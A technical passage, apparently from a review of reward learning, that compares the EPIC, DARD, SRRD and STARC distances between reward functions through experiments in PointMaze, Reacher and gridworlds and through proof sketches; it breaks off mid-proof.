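Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal, to test whether the distances stay useful for learned rewards when the coverage changes. They collected transitions from a random policy, an expert trained on the true reward, and a mixture that switched between the two with probability 0.05 at each step. The random policy's transitions spread widely, while the expert's concentrate around the goal.

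Four rewards were learned from synthetic data: one by regression on the true reward values, one from preferences between short trajectories, and two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). In AIRL, a policy called the generator imitates expert demonstrations while a second model, which contains the learned reward, learns to tell the generator's behaviour from the expert's. One of the AIRL rewards depended only on the state, and the other also depended on the action.

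The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under the three kinds of coverage. The last two columns give the true return of new policies trained on each reward, averaged over nine runs. Values closer to zero are better. The unseen maze has its wall in a different place, so a policy from the training maze would run into it.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, training maze | Return, unseen maze |
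|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC is fairly stable for the four learned rewards: each distance changes by a factor of less than two, and the ranking is the same in all three columns. The NPEC and ERC baselines change much more. The state-only AIRL reward's NPEC distance from the true reward is 96 times the preference reward's under random coverage, but only twice as large under expert coverage. For ERC, the ratio falls from 22 to about 1.5. Still, the preference reward's EPIC distance is 0.057 or 0.100 depending on the coverage, so it makes little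 sense to compare distances computed under different coverage or to set one cut-off for all of them.

The distances also separate the rewards that produced good policies from those that didn't, even in the unseen maze. This is encouraging, but the test isn't demanding, since there are only four learned rewards, in two groups that are far apart. Within the better group, the ranking by return reverses in the unseen maze. Policies trained on the preference reward did better there than policies trained on the true reward, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. No policy can earn a higher true return than an optimal policy for the true reward, so training on the true reward must have failed to find an optimal policy. Some of the disagreement between distances and returns may therefore come from the training algorithm. Gleave and colleagues also compared rewards saved at different points during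 learning, and found that the distance closely tracked the regret.

The AIRL results show that a reward can work on some transitions and fail on others. The generator policies, trained alongside the rewards, earned −5.43 and −5.05 in the training maze, about as much as policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the same AIRL rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generators make but not on those a new policy makes while learning.

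McKinney and colleagues later found a similar failure in a small environment with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies mostly stayed in the inner room, so the data included little from the outer room, and the reward networks sometimes gave it spuriously high rewards. Some new policies then earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks lowered the spurious rewards, and every new policy did at least as well as the original it was compared with.

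### Unusual coverage distributions

Gleave and colleagues also tried four coverage distributions they considered pathological. One kept the agent in a square of side 0.09, half a unit away from the goal. The regression reward's distance there was 0.705, about the same as for an unrelated reward, even though policies trained on it did well. This is probably because the true reward hardly varies inside such a small area, so small errors greatly lower the correlation. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise with a tenth of the true reward's standard deviation, the Pearson distance is 0.05. If the true reward varies only a tenth as much and the noise stays the same, the distance rises to 0.38.

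Another distribution came from a policy that went to the corner opposite the goal. EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards changed under two of the four distributions, according to Gleave and colleagues' figures, although they report a change under only one. The ranking changed substantially in the small square, and the two AIRL rewards swapped places with the corner policy.

A third distribution drew states, actions and next states independently from the random policy's data. It includes physically impossible transitions, but the original regret proof works for this kind of coverage. The regression reward's distance rose from 0.036 to 0.128, although the ranking stayed the same. Coverage that suits the proof can therefore give a less accurate assessment of a learned reward than real transitions do.

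### Mirage

Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward in the table, Mirage, to make the metrics fail. It equals the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than the true reward at the goal. The mirage is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall. A random policy rarely gets there, and an expert is even less likely to, because the mirage isn't near the best route to the goal.

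Under random coverage, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.017, less than half that of the regression reward. Under expert coverage it is 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself. An evaluator using either coverage distribution would have picked Mirage as the best of the five candidates. But policies trained on Mirage earned −30.4 in the training maze, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward. The baseline metrics failed in the same way, giving Mirage distances of at most 0.035 under random coverage and 0.006 under expert coverage.

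Rare errors have little effect on a correlation, even when they greatly change an agent's behaviour. Suppose a learned reward matches the true one except for a bonus of five standard deviations on one sampled transition in 10,000. Ignoring canonicalisation, the Pearson distance is only about 0.025. But an agent optimising the learned reward may do nothing except repeat that transition if it can keep returning to it.

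This doesn't contradict the regret bound, because K depends on the optimal policies of both rewards. Expert coverage closely matches the optimal policy for the true reward, but the optimal policy for Mirage goes to the mirage, so K would have to be huge or infinite. PointMaze is continuous, so its bound replaces K with the distance between the policies' transitions and the sampled ones, which is also large when the samples leave out the area around the mirage.

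An evaluator can't check this condition without knowing where the learned reward would lead an agent. Finding out usually means training a policy on that reward, which EPIC was meant to avoid. Training did expose Mirage, because it pushes the policy toward high rewards, while a fixed sample is drawn without regard to them. But Gleave and colleagues point out that any black-box test, including rollouts, is informative only about the transitions it visits. Rollouts would also have missed the mirage if a second wall had blocked the way to it.

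Gleave and colleagues recommend sampling a broad range of plausible transitions. Mixing transitions from an expert and a random policy worked in PointMaze because the expert often took the agent around the wall and the random policy then led it away from the goal. Mirage's distance rose to 0.397 under this coverage, close to that of the state-only AIRL reward. But the mixture needed an expert, which they had trained on the true reward.

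## How does DARD limit the comparison to transitions that can happen?

EPIC's averages include impossible moves, such as a household robot jumping from the kitchen to the bedroom in one time step. A learned reward's values for such moves could be anything. Wulfe and colleagues designed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) to avoid most of these moves by replacing EPIC's random states with states that the agent could reach in one step.

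### Drawing next states from the dynamics

DARD needs a transition model T, which gives the distribution of next states for each state and action. The model can be a simulator or a neural network trained on recorded data. To transform the reward for a transition (s, a, s'), let A be a random action, let S' be a state that follows s under T, and let S'' be a state that follows s' under T. The transformed reward is

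C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

DARD's transformed reward has the same four terms as EPIC's canonical form, but the random states depend on s and s'. As in EPIC, the DARD distance is the Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards over a coverage distribution.

Shaping still cancels. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward changes the transform by the average of

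[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + γ[γΦ(S'') − Φ(s')] − [γΦ(S') − Φ(s)] − γ[γΦ(S'') − Φ(S')].

The first three brackets cancel Φ(s) and Φ(s'), but they leave γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(S'). In EPIC the corresponding leftover is the same for every transition, so it wouldn't affect a correlation. In DARD the leftover varies with s and s', so it has to be removed. The last bracket removes it because that bracket comes from a transition from S' to S''. The proof works for any T, so two rewards that differ only by shaping and scale have a distance of 0 even if the transition model is badly wrong.

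In the last term, S'' follows s' rather than S', so the term can include impossible transitions from S' to S''. Suppose an agent moves one cell left or right along a line, and we transform the reward for moving from cell 5 to cell 6. S' is then cell 4 or 6, and S'' is cell 5 or 7. No single move leads from 4 to 7. The agent can move from 4 to 5 only by going right, but the estimator that Wulfe and colleagues use pairs this transition with the leftward action, because that action leads from 6 to 5. Half of the transitions in the last term are therefore impossible. They are still much closer to real transitions than EPIC's are, because none spans more than three cells, whereas EPIC would include jumps of up to 99 cells on a line of 100.

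This term also accounts for most of the computation. With 64 possible actions at each state, it takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 reward evaluations per transition, or about 410 million for 100,000 transitions. That is fewer than the roughly one billion EPIC needs with its usual sample sizes. But this count applies only when each action has one possible outcome, and sampling ten outcomes per action would multiply it by 100.

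### Bouncing Balls and Reacher

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, the agent steers to a goal while avoiding other balls that move around at random, a little like a car in traffic. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They compared the true reward with five others:

- **Shaped:** the true reward plus potential shaping based on the distance to the goal.
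- **Feasible only:** the shaped reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones.
- **Regression:** a neural network fitted to the shaped reward on real transitions.
- **Regression on random pairs:** the same kind of network, fitted to transitions with randomly paired states, like those in EPIC's averages.
- **Preferences:** a network fitted to comparisons between trajectories, with labels generated from the true return.

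They ran the whole procedure, from collecting data to training policies, with five random seeds. For each reward, the table gives the average distances from the true reward when the coverage came from random actions, and the average true return of policies trained on that reward.

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
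| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Feasible only | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression on random pairs | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The feasible-only reward tests the basic idea, because it differs from the shaped reward only on transitions that never occur and so trains equally good policies. DARD gives it a distance of 0, while EPIC gives it 0.642 in Bouncing Balls. Without any canonicalisation, the distance between the true reward and the shaped one is also 0.642. EPIC probably averages almost entirely over noise, which comes to about zero, so subtracting the averages removes none of the shaping. DARD's distance of exactly 0 suggests that the feasibility test was lenient, since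 it must have accepted the slightly impossible transitions in DARD's last term.

EPIC's large distance is not an error if the dynamics might change, because the noise would then matter. Wulfe and colleagues accept that there could be good reason to treat such rewards as different.

The two regression networks show how much EPIC depends on a learned reward's values for impossible transitions. In Bouncing Balls, policies trained with either network were equally good, but the EPIC distance was 0.690 for the network trained on real transitions and 0.014 for the one trained on random pairs. The second network had learned sensible values for the kind of transition that EPIC uses.

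In Reacher, EPIC ranked the preference reward (distance 0.165) above the regression reward (0.182), although the preference reward's policies earned 32.8 and the regression reward's earned 82.3. The two distances differ by only about one and a half standard errors, so it is fairer to say that EPIC didn't separate the rewards than that it reliably ranked the worse one higher. DARD ranked them correctly, with a gap several times its standard error. With coverage from an expert policy, DARD gave 0.184 to the regression reward and 0.251 to the preference reward, while EPIC gave 0.175 and 0.170.

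DARD ranked the rewards well, but the size of its distances is harder to interpret. With random actions, a distance of 0.110 corresponded to a small loss of return in Bouncing Balls, while a distance of 0.064 corresponded to a loss of more than half the return in Reacher.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DARD as "more predictive and accurate" than EPIC. The experiments support this, but under conditions that favoured DARD. In Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues gave the reward networks input features designed to go wrong on impossible transitions, including the squared distance between a ball's old and new positions. In Reacher, they lengthened the time step and added a bonus for reaching the goal, so that neighbouring transitions would have clearly different rewards.

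Wulfe and colleagues also tested a wider range of rewards in Reacher, generating 128 reward functions by randomly weighting three components: distance from the goal, size of the action, and whether the arm had reached the goal. Small DARD distances generally went with high returns, largely because of the sign of the third weight. When it was negative, the agent learned to keep the arm away from the goal. However, some rewards close to the true one gave low returns because the agent rarely reached the goal and so had little to learn from. Others had large distances but gave high returns. They hardly penalised large actions, but the agent incurred heavy penalties for only a few steps before it reached the goal and stopped.

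### Using a learned transition model

Outside a simulator, the evaluator usually has to learn the transition model too. Wulfe and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the next state and recomputed the distances. In Bouncing Balls, every distance stayed within 0.002 of its earlier value. Using a learned model for DARD is easier than planning with one, because DARD needs predictions only one step ahead, so errors have little chance to build up.

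In Reacher, the results also barely changed with random actions, but with expert coverage the regression reward's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143 and the preference reward's from 0.251 to 0.210. An expert keeps the tip of the arm near the target, where a tiny movement decides whether it gets the bonus. The network overestimated these movements, so it often predicted that the tip would land clearly outside the bonus zone. The learned rewards are more accurate there, so their distances came out too low.

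A transition model can also miss the transitions that matter most. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of two driving rewards that differ only in collisions. Collisions are rare, so a learned model might never predict one, and DARD could then give the two rewards a distance of 0. DARD would still detect the difference if the coverage data contained collisions, because the first term of the transform is the reward for the recorded transition. Conversely, if the model predicts impossible next states, two rewards that agree on every possible transition can look different, which is the problem DARD was supposed to solve.

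Even a perfect transition model describes only the current dynamics. If a robot works on a dry floor, DARD largely ignores the rewards for slipping, so a small distance is weak evidence about what would happen on a wet one. EPIC includes such cases, but it can only use whatever values the learned reward gives them. Neither metric can make up for missing training data, so the choice between them depends partly on whether the evaluator expects the dynamics to change and how far they trust the learned reward outside its training data.

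### When neighbouring rewards are almost the same

DARD did badly in PointMaze, where Gleave and colleagues had tested EPIC. Wulfe and colleagues measured the distance between the true reward and a reward fitted to it by regression. With random actions, the distance was 0.195 under DARD and 0.015 under EPIC. With expert coverage, it was 0.480 under DARD and 0.034 under EPIC.

The agent in PointMaze moves very little in one time step, so all the transitions from a state have nearly the same reward. DARD subtracts averages over these neighbours, which removes most of the true reward but leaves the learned reward's errors. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 across the maze but only 0.05 after the subtraction, and the learned reward adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. Before the subtraction, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.9998 and the Pearson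 distance is 0.01. If the errors stay about the same size, the correlation afterwards is 0.93 and the distance is 0.19.

To check this explanation, Wulfe and colleagues made the time step five times longer, so that neighbouring transitions had more varied rewards. The DARD distance with random actions fell to 0.016, compared with 0.006 for EPIC. PointMaze also suits EPIC because its true reward doesn't depend on the next state. A learned reward therefore tends not to depend on it either, so EPIC's use of impossible next states matters less.

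EPIC's 0.015 may not have been the better assessment of the learned reward. Policies trained on that reward earned −8.0, while policies trained on the true reward earned −4.7. This gap is larger than the one Gleave and colleagues found, and Wulfe and colleagues say they couldn't exactly reproduce the earlier returns. Still, short time steps and smooth rewards, such as the distance to a target, are common in robotics, so DARD is unsuitable for many physical tasks where its assumption of fixed dynamics is reasonable.

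### Impossible transitions can still change the distance

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD's transform, unlike EPIC's canonical form, is not a shaped version of the original reward. Its last term, γR(S', A, S''), depends on s and s' together and generally can't be split into one part for each state. They add that applying the transform twice may give a different result from applying it once.

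There is also no proof that a small DARD distance limits regret. The proof for EPIC ends by undoing the shaping, a step that doesn't work for DARD. Skalse and colleagues note that a bound might still exist, but without one, two rewards could have a small DARD distance and a very large regret. In their experiments on random environments, DARD's correlation with regret was about the same as EPIC's.

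They also leave open whether two rewards with the same transform must differ only by shaping. For bounded rewards and γ below 1, the answer is yes. The transform is linear, so it is enough to show that a reward R whose transform is zero on every transition consists only of shaping. Let V(s) be the expected return under R, starting from s, for a policy that always chooses its actions from the distribution of A. The function V(s) − γV(s') is pure shaping, with potential −V, so its transform is also zero. It has the same average reward as R for leaving each state. Let D be the difference between R and this function. The terms for leaving s and s' then vanish from D's transform, and what remains is

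D(s, a, s') = γE[D(S', A, S'')].

The largest absolute value of D is therefore at most γ times itself, so D must be zero.

The more practical objection is that rewards for impossible transitions still affect the distance. Skalse and colleagues show this with three states in a ring and γ = 0.9. Both available actions move the agent from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. Two rewards are 0 on every possible transition. On impossible transitions, the first is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and the second is the reverse. The agent always gets 0 under either reward, so both rank all policies equally.

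To find the transform of an impossible transition, such as staying in state 1, note that the state after s is 2 and the state after s' is also 2. The two middle terms are zero because they use possible transitions. But the last term uses a transition from 2 to 2, which is impossible and has an average reward of 0.5 over the two actions. The transform therefore subtracts 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The same happens for every impossible transition, which gives these values:

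| Transition | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Possible, either action | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible, action 1 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| Impossible, action 2 | −0.45 | 0.55 |

Each row contains 6 of the 18 combinations of state, action and next state. If the coverage distribution is uniform over all 18, the correlation is −0.993 and the DARD distance is about 0.998, so the two rewards look like almost perfect opposites.

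This result depends on the coverage. Skalse and colleagues define DARD with s and s' drawn independently, so most of the transitions they compare are impossible. Wulfe and colleagues use transitions the agent actually made. With that coverage, both transformed rewards would be 0 everywhere on the ring, so their correlation would be undefined.

Limiting coverage to transitions that can happen doesn't always remove the problem, though. Suppose an agent starts at J and can go left to K or right to M. K always leads to L, and M always leads to N. The agent then stays at L or N. The true reward is 1 for going left from J and 0 otherwise. A learned reward is identical except that it gives 8 for jumping from M to L, which can't happen. Let γ be 0.5 and let both actions be equally likely.

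For the move from J to K, S' is K or M and S'' is L, so the last term includes the impossible jump half the time. The true reward's transform for this move is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the learned reward's is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5. For the move from J to M, both transforms are −0.5, and for all later moves they are 0. The learned reward is higher for going left, but its transform is higher for going right. If the coverage consists of the four moves J→K, J→M, K→L and M→N in equal proportions, the correlation is −0.58 and the DARD distance is 0.89, although the two rewards are equal on every transition the agent can make.

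In a physical environment, the transitions in the last term usually resemble real ones, so a learned reward is unlikely to be this inaccurate on them. But the example shows that DARD relies on the learned reward extrapolating sensibly over short distances. This can fail when a wall or a collision makes two nearby states very different.

### Rewards known only on recorded transitions

Like EPIC, DARD can leave some shaping behind when the rewards exist only as labels on recorded transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues proposed a third distance in 2025, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which relies more heavily on recorded transitions. It uses six sets of states:

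| Set | States it contains |
|---|---|
| S₁ | States that follow s' |
| S₂ | Non-terminal states that follow s |
| S₃ | Starting states of all sampled transitions |
| S₄ | States that follow S₃ |
| S₅ | States that follow S₁ |
| S₆ | States that follow S₂ |

The canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

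The first three terms in the average remove Φ(s) and Φ(s') but leave the potentials of S₁ to S₄. Each of the last four terms starts in one of these sets and cancels that set's potential. These four terms also introduce the potentials of S₅ and S₆, each once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so those potentials cancel too.

Only the last two terms use pairs of states that may not follow each other, and some recorded transitions are available even for these, because S₃ contains S₂ and S₄ contains S₁. Skalse and colleagues' objection to DARD also does not apply to these terms. Each depends on s or s' but not both, so the canonical form is a shaped version of the reward as long as S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution.

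Nyanhongo and colleagues support SRRD with a theorem about the shaping that remains when transitions are missing. If M is the largest absolute potential and Z the largest absolute reward, the theorem bounds the relative error by M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. In the proof, the leftover shaping can be as large as 2M for all three methods. The bounds differ because the proof divides 2M by Z times the number of reward terms that remain, which is six for SRRD, three for DARD and two for EPIC. The theorem therefore doesn't show that SRRD leaves less shaping behind, and Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that it may not predict how the methods rank in practice.

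They also prove a regret bound of 32K‖R_A‖d/(1 − γ), twice EPIC's. One step of the proof assumes that the next states have the same distribution wherever the agent starts. Under that condition SRRD and EPIC have the same canonical form, so the proof doesn't cover the sparse data they designed SRRD for.

Experiments provide better evidence. On 20-by-20 versions of Gridworld and Bouncing Balls, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was always 0. They sampled each reward with between 1 and 2,000 runs of a random policy and measured the distance on the transitions that both samples contained. Averaged over 200 trials, SRRD approached 0 with fewer transitions than DARD, and DARD generally did better than EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the samples always contained less than 10 per cent of all conceivable transitions,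 and EPIC did barely better than a Pearson distance without canonicalisation.

SRRD can still be far from the correct distance, which is zero for equivalent rewards. In another test, on a 15-by-15 grid, Nyanhongo and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations and compared two shaped samples of it, which should have been equivalent. Depending on the policy that collected the data, SRRD gave distances between 0.56 and 0.64, while EPIC and DARD gave distances between 0.63 and 0.70. Even when the samples included every feasible transition, SRRD gave about 0.58, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.33.

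Regression on the recorded rewards can also fill in the missing ones. In Nyanhongo and colleagues' tests, this generally improved all three distances when the reward was a polynomial in the features of the state and action. It tended to make them worse when the reward was sinusoidal or random, because the regression then predicted the missing rewards poorly.

Their largest experiment used the distances to identify agents. They took groups of trajectories from agents with different behaviour, assigned or inferred a reward for each group, and classified each new reward by the labels of its nearest neighbours. The data came from seven domains, including the game StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward, and than DARD in 24. In most combinations the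 gain was only a few percentage points. The largest gain was in a simulated drone battle, where SRRD identified 78.3 per cent of agents correctly, DARD 65.1 per cent and EPIC 63.7 per cent.

DARD's advantage over EPIC didn't carry over to this task. EPIC was more accurate in 16 of the 28 cases, including all four with robot manipulation. The rewards covered only recorded transitions and there was no transition model to sample from, so DARD was used outside the setting it was made for. The task was also to identify an agent, which is a different problem from predicting how much regret a reward would cause.

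SRRD's lead shrinks when the rewards differ by more than shaping. Its lead over EPIC averages 5.5 percentage points for hand-specified rewards, some of which Nyanhongo and colleagues had modified with potential shaping, and 3.2 points for rewards inferred from behaviour. They also added random noise to the shaped copies in Gridworld. SRRD was still ahead with noise up to the size of the largest reward, but when the noise was up to five times that size, SRRD, DARD and EPIC all gave about the same distances as a plain Pearson distance. A large distance is reasonable in that case because the noise makes the rewards genuinely different, but the result means that a more elaborate canonical form helps only when potential shaping makes up much of the difference between two rewards.

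## What does STARC guarantee that EPIC and DARD do not?

Two rewards can rank every policy the same way even when they differ by more than shaping and scale. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) removes this extra difference. EPIC and DARD don't, so they can assign a large distance to rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, a STARC distance is small if and only if the worst-case regret is small. The result applies to one environment at a time, so STARC, unlike EPIC, depends on the environment's dynamics.

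### Moving reward between next states

Suppose an action in state s leads to s₁ with probability 0.8 and to s₂ with probability 0.2. One reward function gives 1 for landing in s₁ and 0 for landing in s₂. Another gives 0 for s₁ and 4 for s₂. The action's expected reward is 0.8 under both, so every policy that uses it is worth the same under both.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, named this kind of change S'-redistribution. Two rewards differ by S'-redistribution if

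E[R₁(s, a, S')] = E[R₂(s, a, S')]

for every state s and action a, where the environment's transition rule determines S'. Impossible next states have no weight in these averages, so their rewards can change freely. The definition depends on the dynamics. If s₁ and s₂ were equally likely, the two rewards above would average 0.5 and 2, and they would no longer be equivalent.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution. Shaping and scaling preserve the ranking in every environment. S'-redistribution preserves it in the given environment because it doesn't change any policy's expected return there. The harder part of the theorem is that no other transformation preserves the ranking.

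This explains why EPIC can assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that rank all policies the same way. The two rewards in the earlier example, which swap the values 1 and ε between two next states, differ only by S'-redistribution and scaling in any given environment.

Requiring two rewards to rank all policies the same way is stricter than requiring them to have the same best policy. In the earlier example with states A, B and C, an optimal agent goes to A under both rewards. The two rewards still rank other policies differently, so the STARC distance between them is positive even while A is reachable.

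### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

Computing a STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Canonicalise each reward, so that two rewards get the same canonical form exactly when they differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution.
2. Divide each canonical reward by its size, which removes differences in scale. If a canonical reward is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

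The first step must be linear, and it may change a reward only by shaping and S'-redistribution. The second step needs a norm, which measures a vector's size. Common norms are L1 (the sum of absolute values), L2 (the square root of the sum of squares) and L∞ (the largest absolute value). The third step can use any norm of the difference. STARC is therefore a family of distances, and the evaluator has to pick one. Because of the exception in step 2, a STARC distance is defined even for a reward that consists only of shaping, whereas EPIC's is not.

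The most practical way to canonicalise is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). Choose any policy and keep it fixed. Let V(s) be that policy's expected return from state s, as scored by the reward R. Then

C(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where the average is over the next states that can follow s and a. The result is the same for every s', which is how VAL removes S'-redistribution. Shaping adds γΦ(S') − Φ(s) to the reward, but it also lowers V(s) by Φ(s) and V(S') by Φ(S'), so everything cancels.

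VAL outputs the advantage of action a, which is the return from taking a once and then following the fixed policy, minus the return from following that policy throughout. The policy doesn't have to be good, but it must be the same for both rewards. Skalse and colleagues used one that picks actions uniformly at random.

In the earlier two-state example, γ is 0.5 and R gives 1 for moving from x to y. A uniformly random policy has V(x) = 0.75 and V(y) = 0.25. The canonical reward for going from x to y is therefore

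1 − 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375.

Staying in x gets −0.375, going from y to x gets 0.125, and staying in y gets −0.125, the same values as under EPIC. But if actions had no effect and the next state were always random, VAL would give 0 for every transition. All policies would then have the same return, and the STARC distance between any two such rewards would be 0.

Exactly one of the rewards that differ from R by shaping and S'-redistribution has the smallest L2 norm, and it can also serve as the canonical form. Finding it requires too much computation for most experiments, but it is convenient in proofs, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses it to study reward learning in theory.

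### EPIC's shaping term as a value function

EPIC and VAL agree in the two-state example because EPIC also subtracts a value function, though one from an imaginary environment. Suppose every action leads to a random state drawn from D_S, and a policy draws its actions from D_A. Let m(s) again be the average reward for leaving s, and m_avg its average over states. The policy's value is

V(s) = m(s) + γV_avg.

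Averaging both sides over states gives V_avg = m_avg/(1 − γ). Substituting V into VAL's expression, without averaging over next states, gives

R(s, a, s') − V(s) + γV(s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γ(1 − γ)V_avg.

The last term equals −γm_avg, so the right-hand side is EPIC's canonical form. The numbers match in the two-state example because a uniformly random policy makes the real environment behave like the imaginary one.

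To remove S'-redistribution, VAL has to take V from the environment in which the evaluator wants to compare the rewards. Skalse and colleagues remark that VAL still works if V comes from a different environment, perhaps one designed to make V easy to compute, but this is correct only for shaping. An evaluator who only needs to remove shaping could take V from EPIC's imaginary environment and avoid estimating values in the real one. To see why this fails for S'-redistribution, suppose we add 1 to R for choosing "go to y" in x and staying in x. This transition never happens if actions work, so the change is an S'-redistribution and should leave the canonical form unchanged. The transition does happen in the imaginary environment, so V(x) rises from 0.75 to 1.125 and V(y) from 0.25 to 0.375. The canonical reward for going from x to y then falls from 0.375 to about 0.06.

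### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues measure regret as a share of what is at stake. Let J₁(π) be a policy's expected return under R₁, and let the range of R₁ be the highest expected return any policy can get minus the lowest. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (range of R₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

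If an agent switches from π₁ to a policy with at least as high a return under R₂, the distance limits how much return the agent can lose under R₁. A small distance is therefore enough to ensure low regret, so a sound distance has no false positives.

A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) has

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (range of R₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

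A complete distance must also be 0 when all policies have the same expected return under R₁ and all have the same expected return under R₂. It has no false negatives, because whenever the distance is large, some change of policy that does not lower expected return under R₂ would lower it substantially under R₁.

Both definitions consider every pair of policies, which makes them demanding. In the two-state example, the rival reward gives 1 for moving from y to x. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in either state:

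| Policy | Return under R | Return under the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 0 |
| Leave x, stay in y | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay in x, leave y | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leave both | 1 | 1 |
| Leave x always, leave y 40% of the time | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Leaving both states is best under either reward, so an agent that fully optimised the rival would lose nothing. But the policy in the last row and the policy that stays in x and leaves y have the same value under the rival, while under R the second is worse by 0.75. R has a range of 1, so the worst-case regret is 75 per cent. The STARC distance, computed with VAL and half the L2 distance, is about 0.45.

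This matters less the more thoroughly the agent optimises. Training often stops before reaching an optimal policy, and then the ranking of mediocre policies is important. An evaluator who cares only about fully optimised agents would find the distance of 0.45 too pessimistic. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

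### The angle between two rewards

The proofs are easier to follow with a geometric picture. A policy's occupancy measure is a list of numbers, one for each transition. Each number is the sum, over all time steps, of the probability that the policy makes that transition at that step, discounted by γ per step. Multiplying each number by the reward for its transition and adding up the results gives the policy's expected return.

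If we plot every policy's occupancy measure as a point, the points fill a solid with flat sides and corners. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and policies further along that direction have higher returns. Shaping and S'-redistribution add only components perpendicular to the solid, which don't affect the ranking of policies.

In a grid with nine states and five actions, a reward function consists of 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 numbers, nine for each of the 45 state-action pairs. S'-redistribution can change each set of nine as long as its average stays the same, so eight are free, which accounts for 45 × 8 = 360 dimensions. Shaping accounts for nine more, one per state. The remaining 36 are the dimensions of the solid, since a policy has four free probabilities in each of the nine states.

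Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a reward can be canonicalised by projecting it onto the dimensions of the solid formed by all policies' occupancy measures. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order if the angle between their projections is 0°, and in reverse order if it is 180°. Every STARC distance between two rewards lies between two constant multiples of this angle.

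The proof of soundness begins much like EPIC's. If two standardised rewards differ by at most δ on every transition, a change of policy that does not reduce return under one can reduce return under the other by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). Because there are finitely many transitions, δ is at most a constant times the distance, whichever norm the evaluator chose.

The last step is to undo the normalisation, which multiplies the regret by the size of R₁'s canonical form. Skalse and colleagues show that the range is a norm on canonical rewards, and any two norms on a finite-dimensional space differ by at most a constant factor. The size of the canonical form is therefore at most a constant times the range of R₁, which gives the bound.

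For completeness, the proof uses the fact that the solid has some width in each of its dimensions, so it contains a ball with some diameter w. Slice the ball through its centre with the plane that contains both projected rewards. The slice is a circle, and one of its diameters is perpendicular to R₂. The policies at the two ends of that diameter have the same return under R₂. Under R₁, their returns differ by

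w × (length of the projected R₁) × sin θ,

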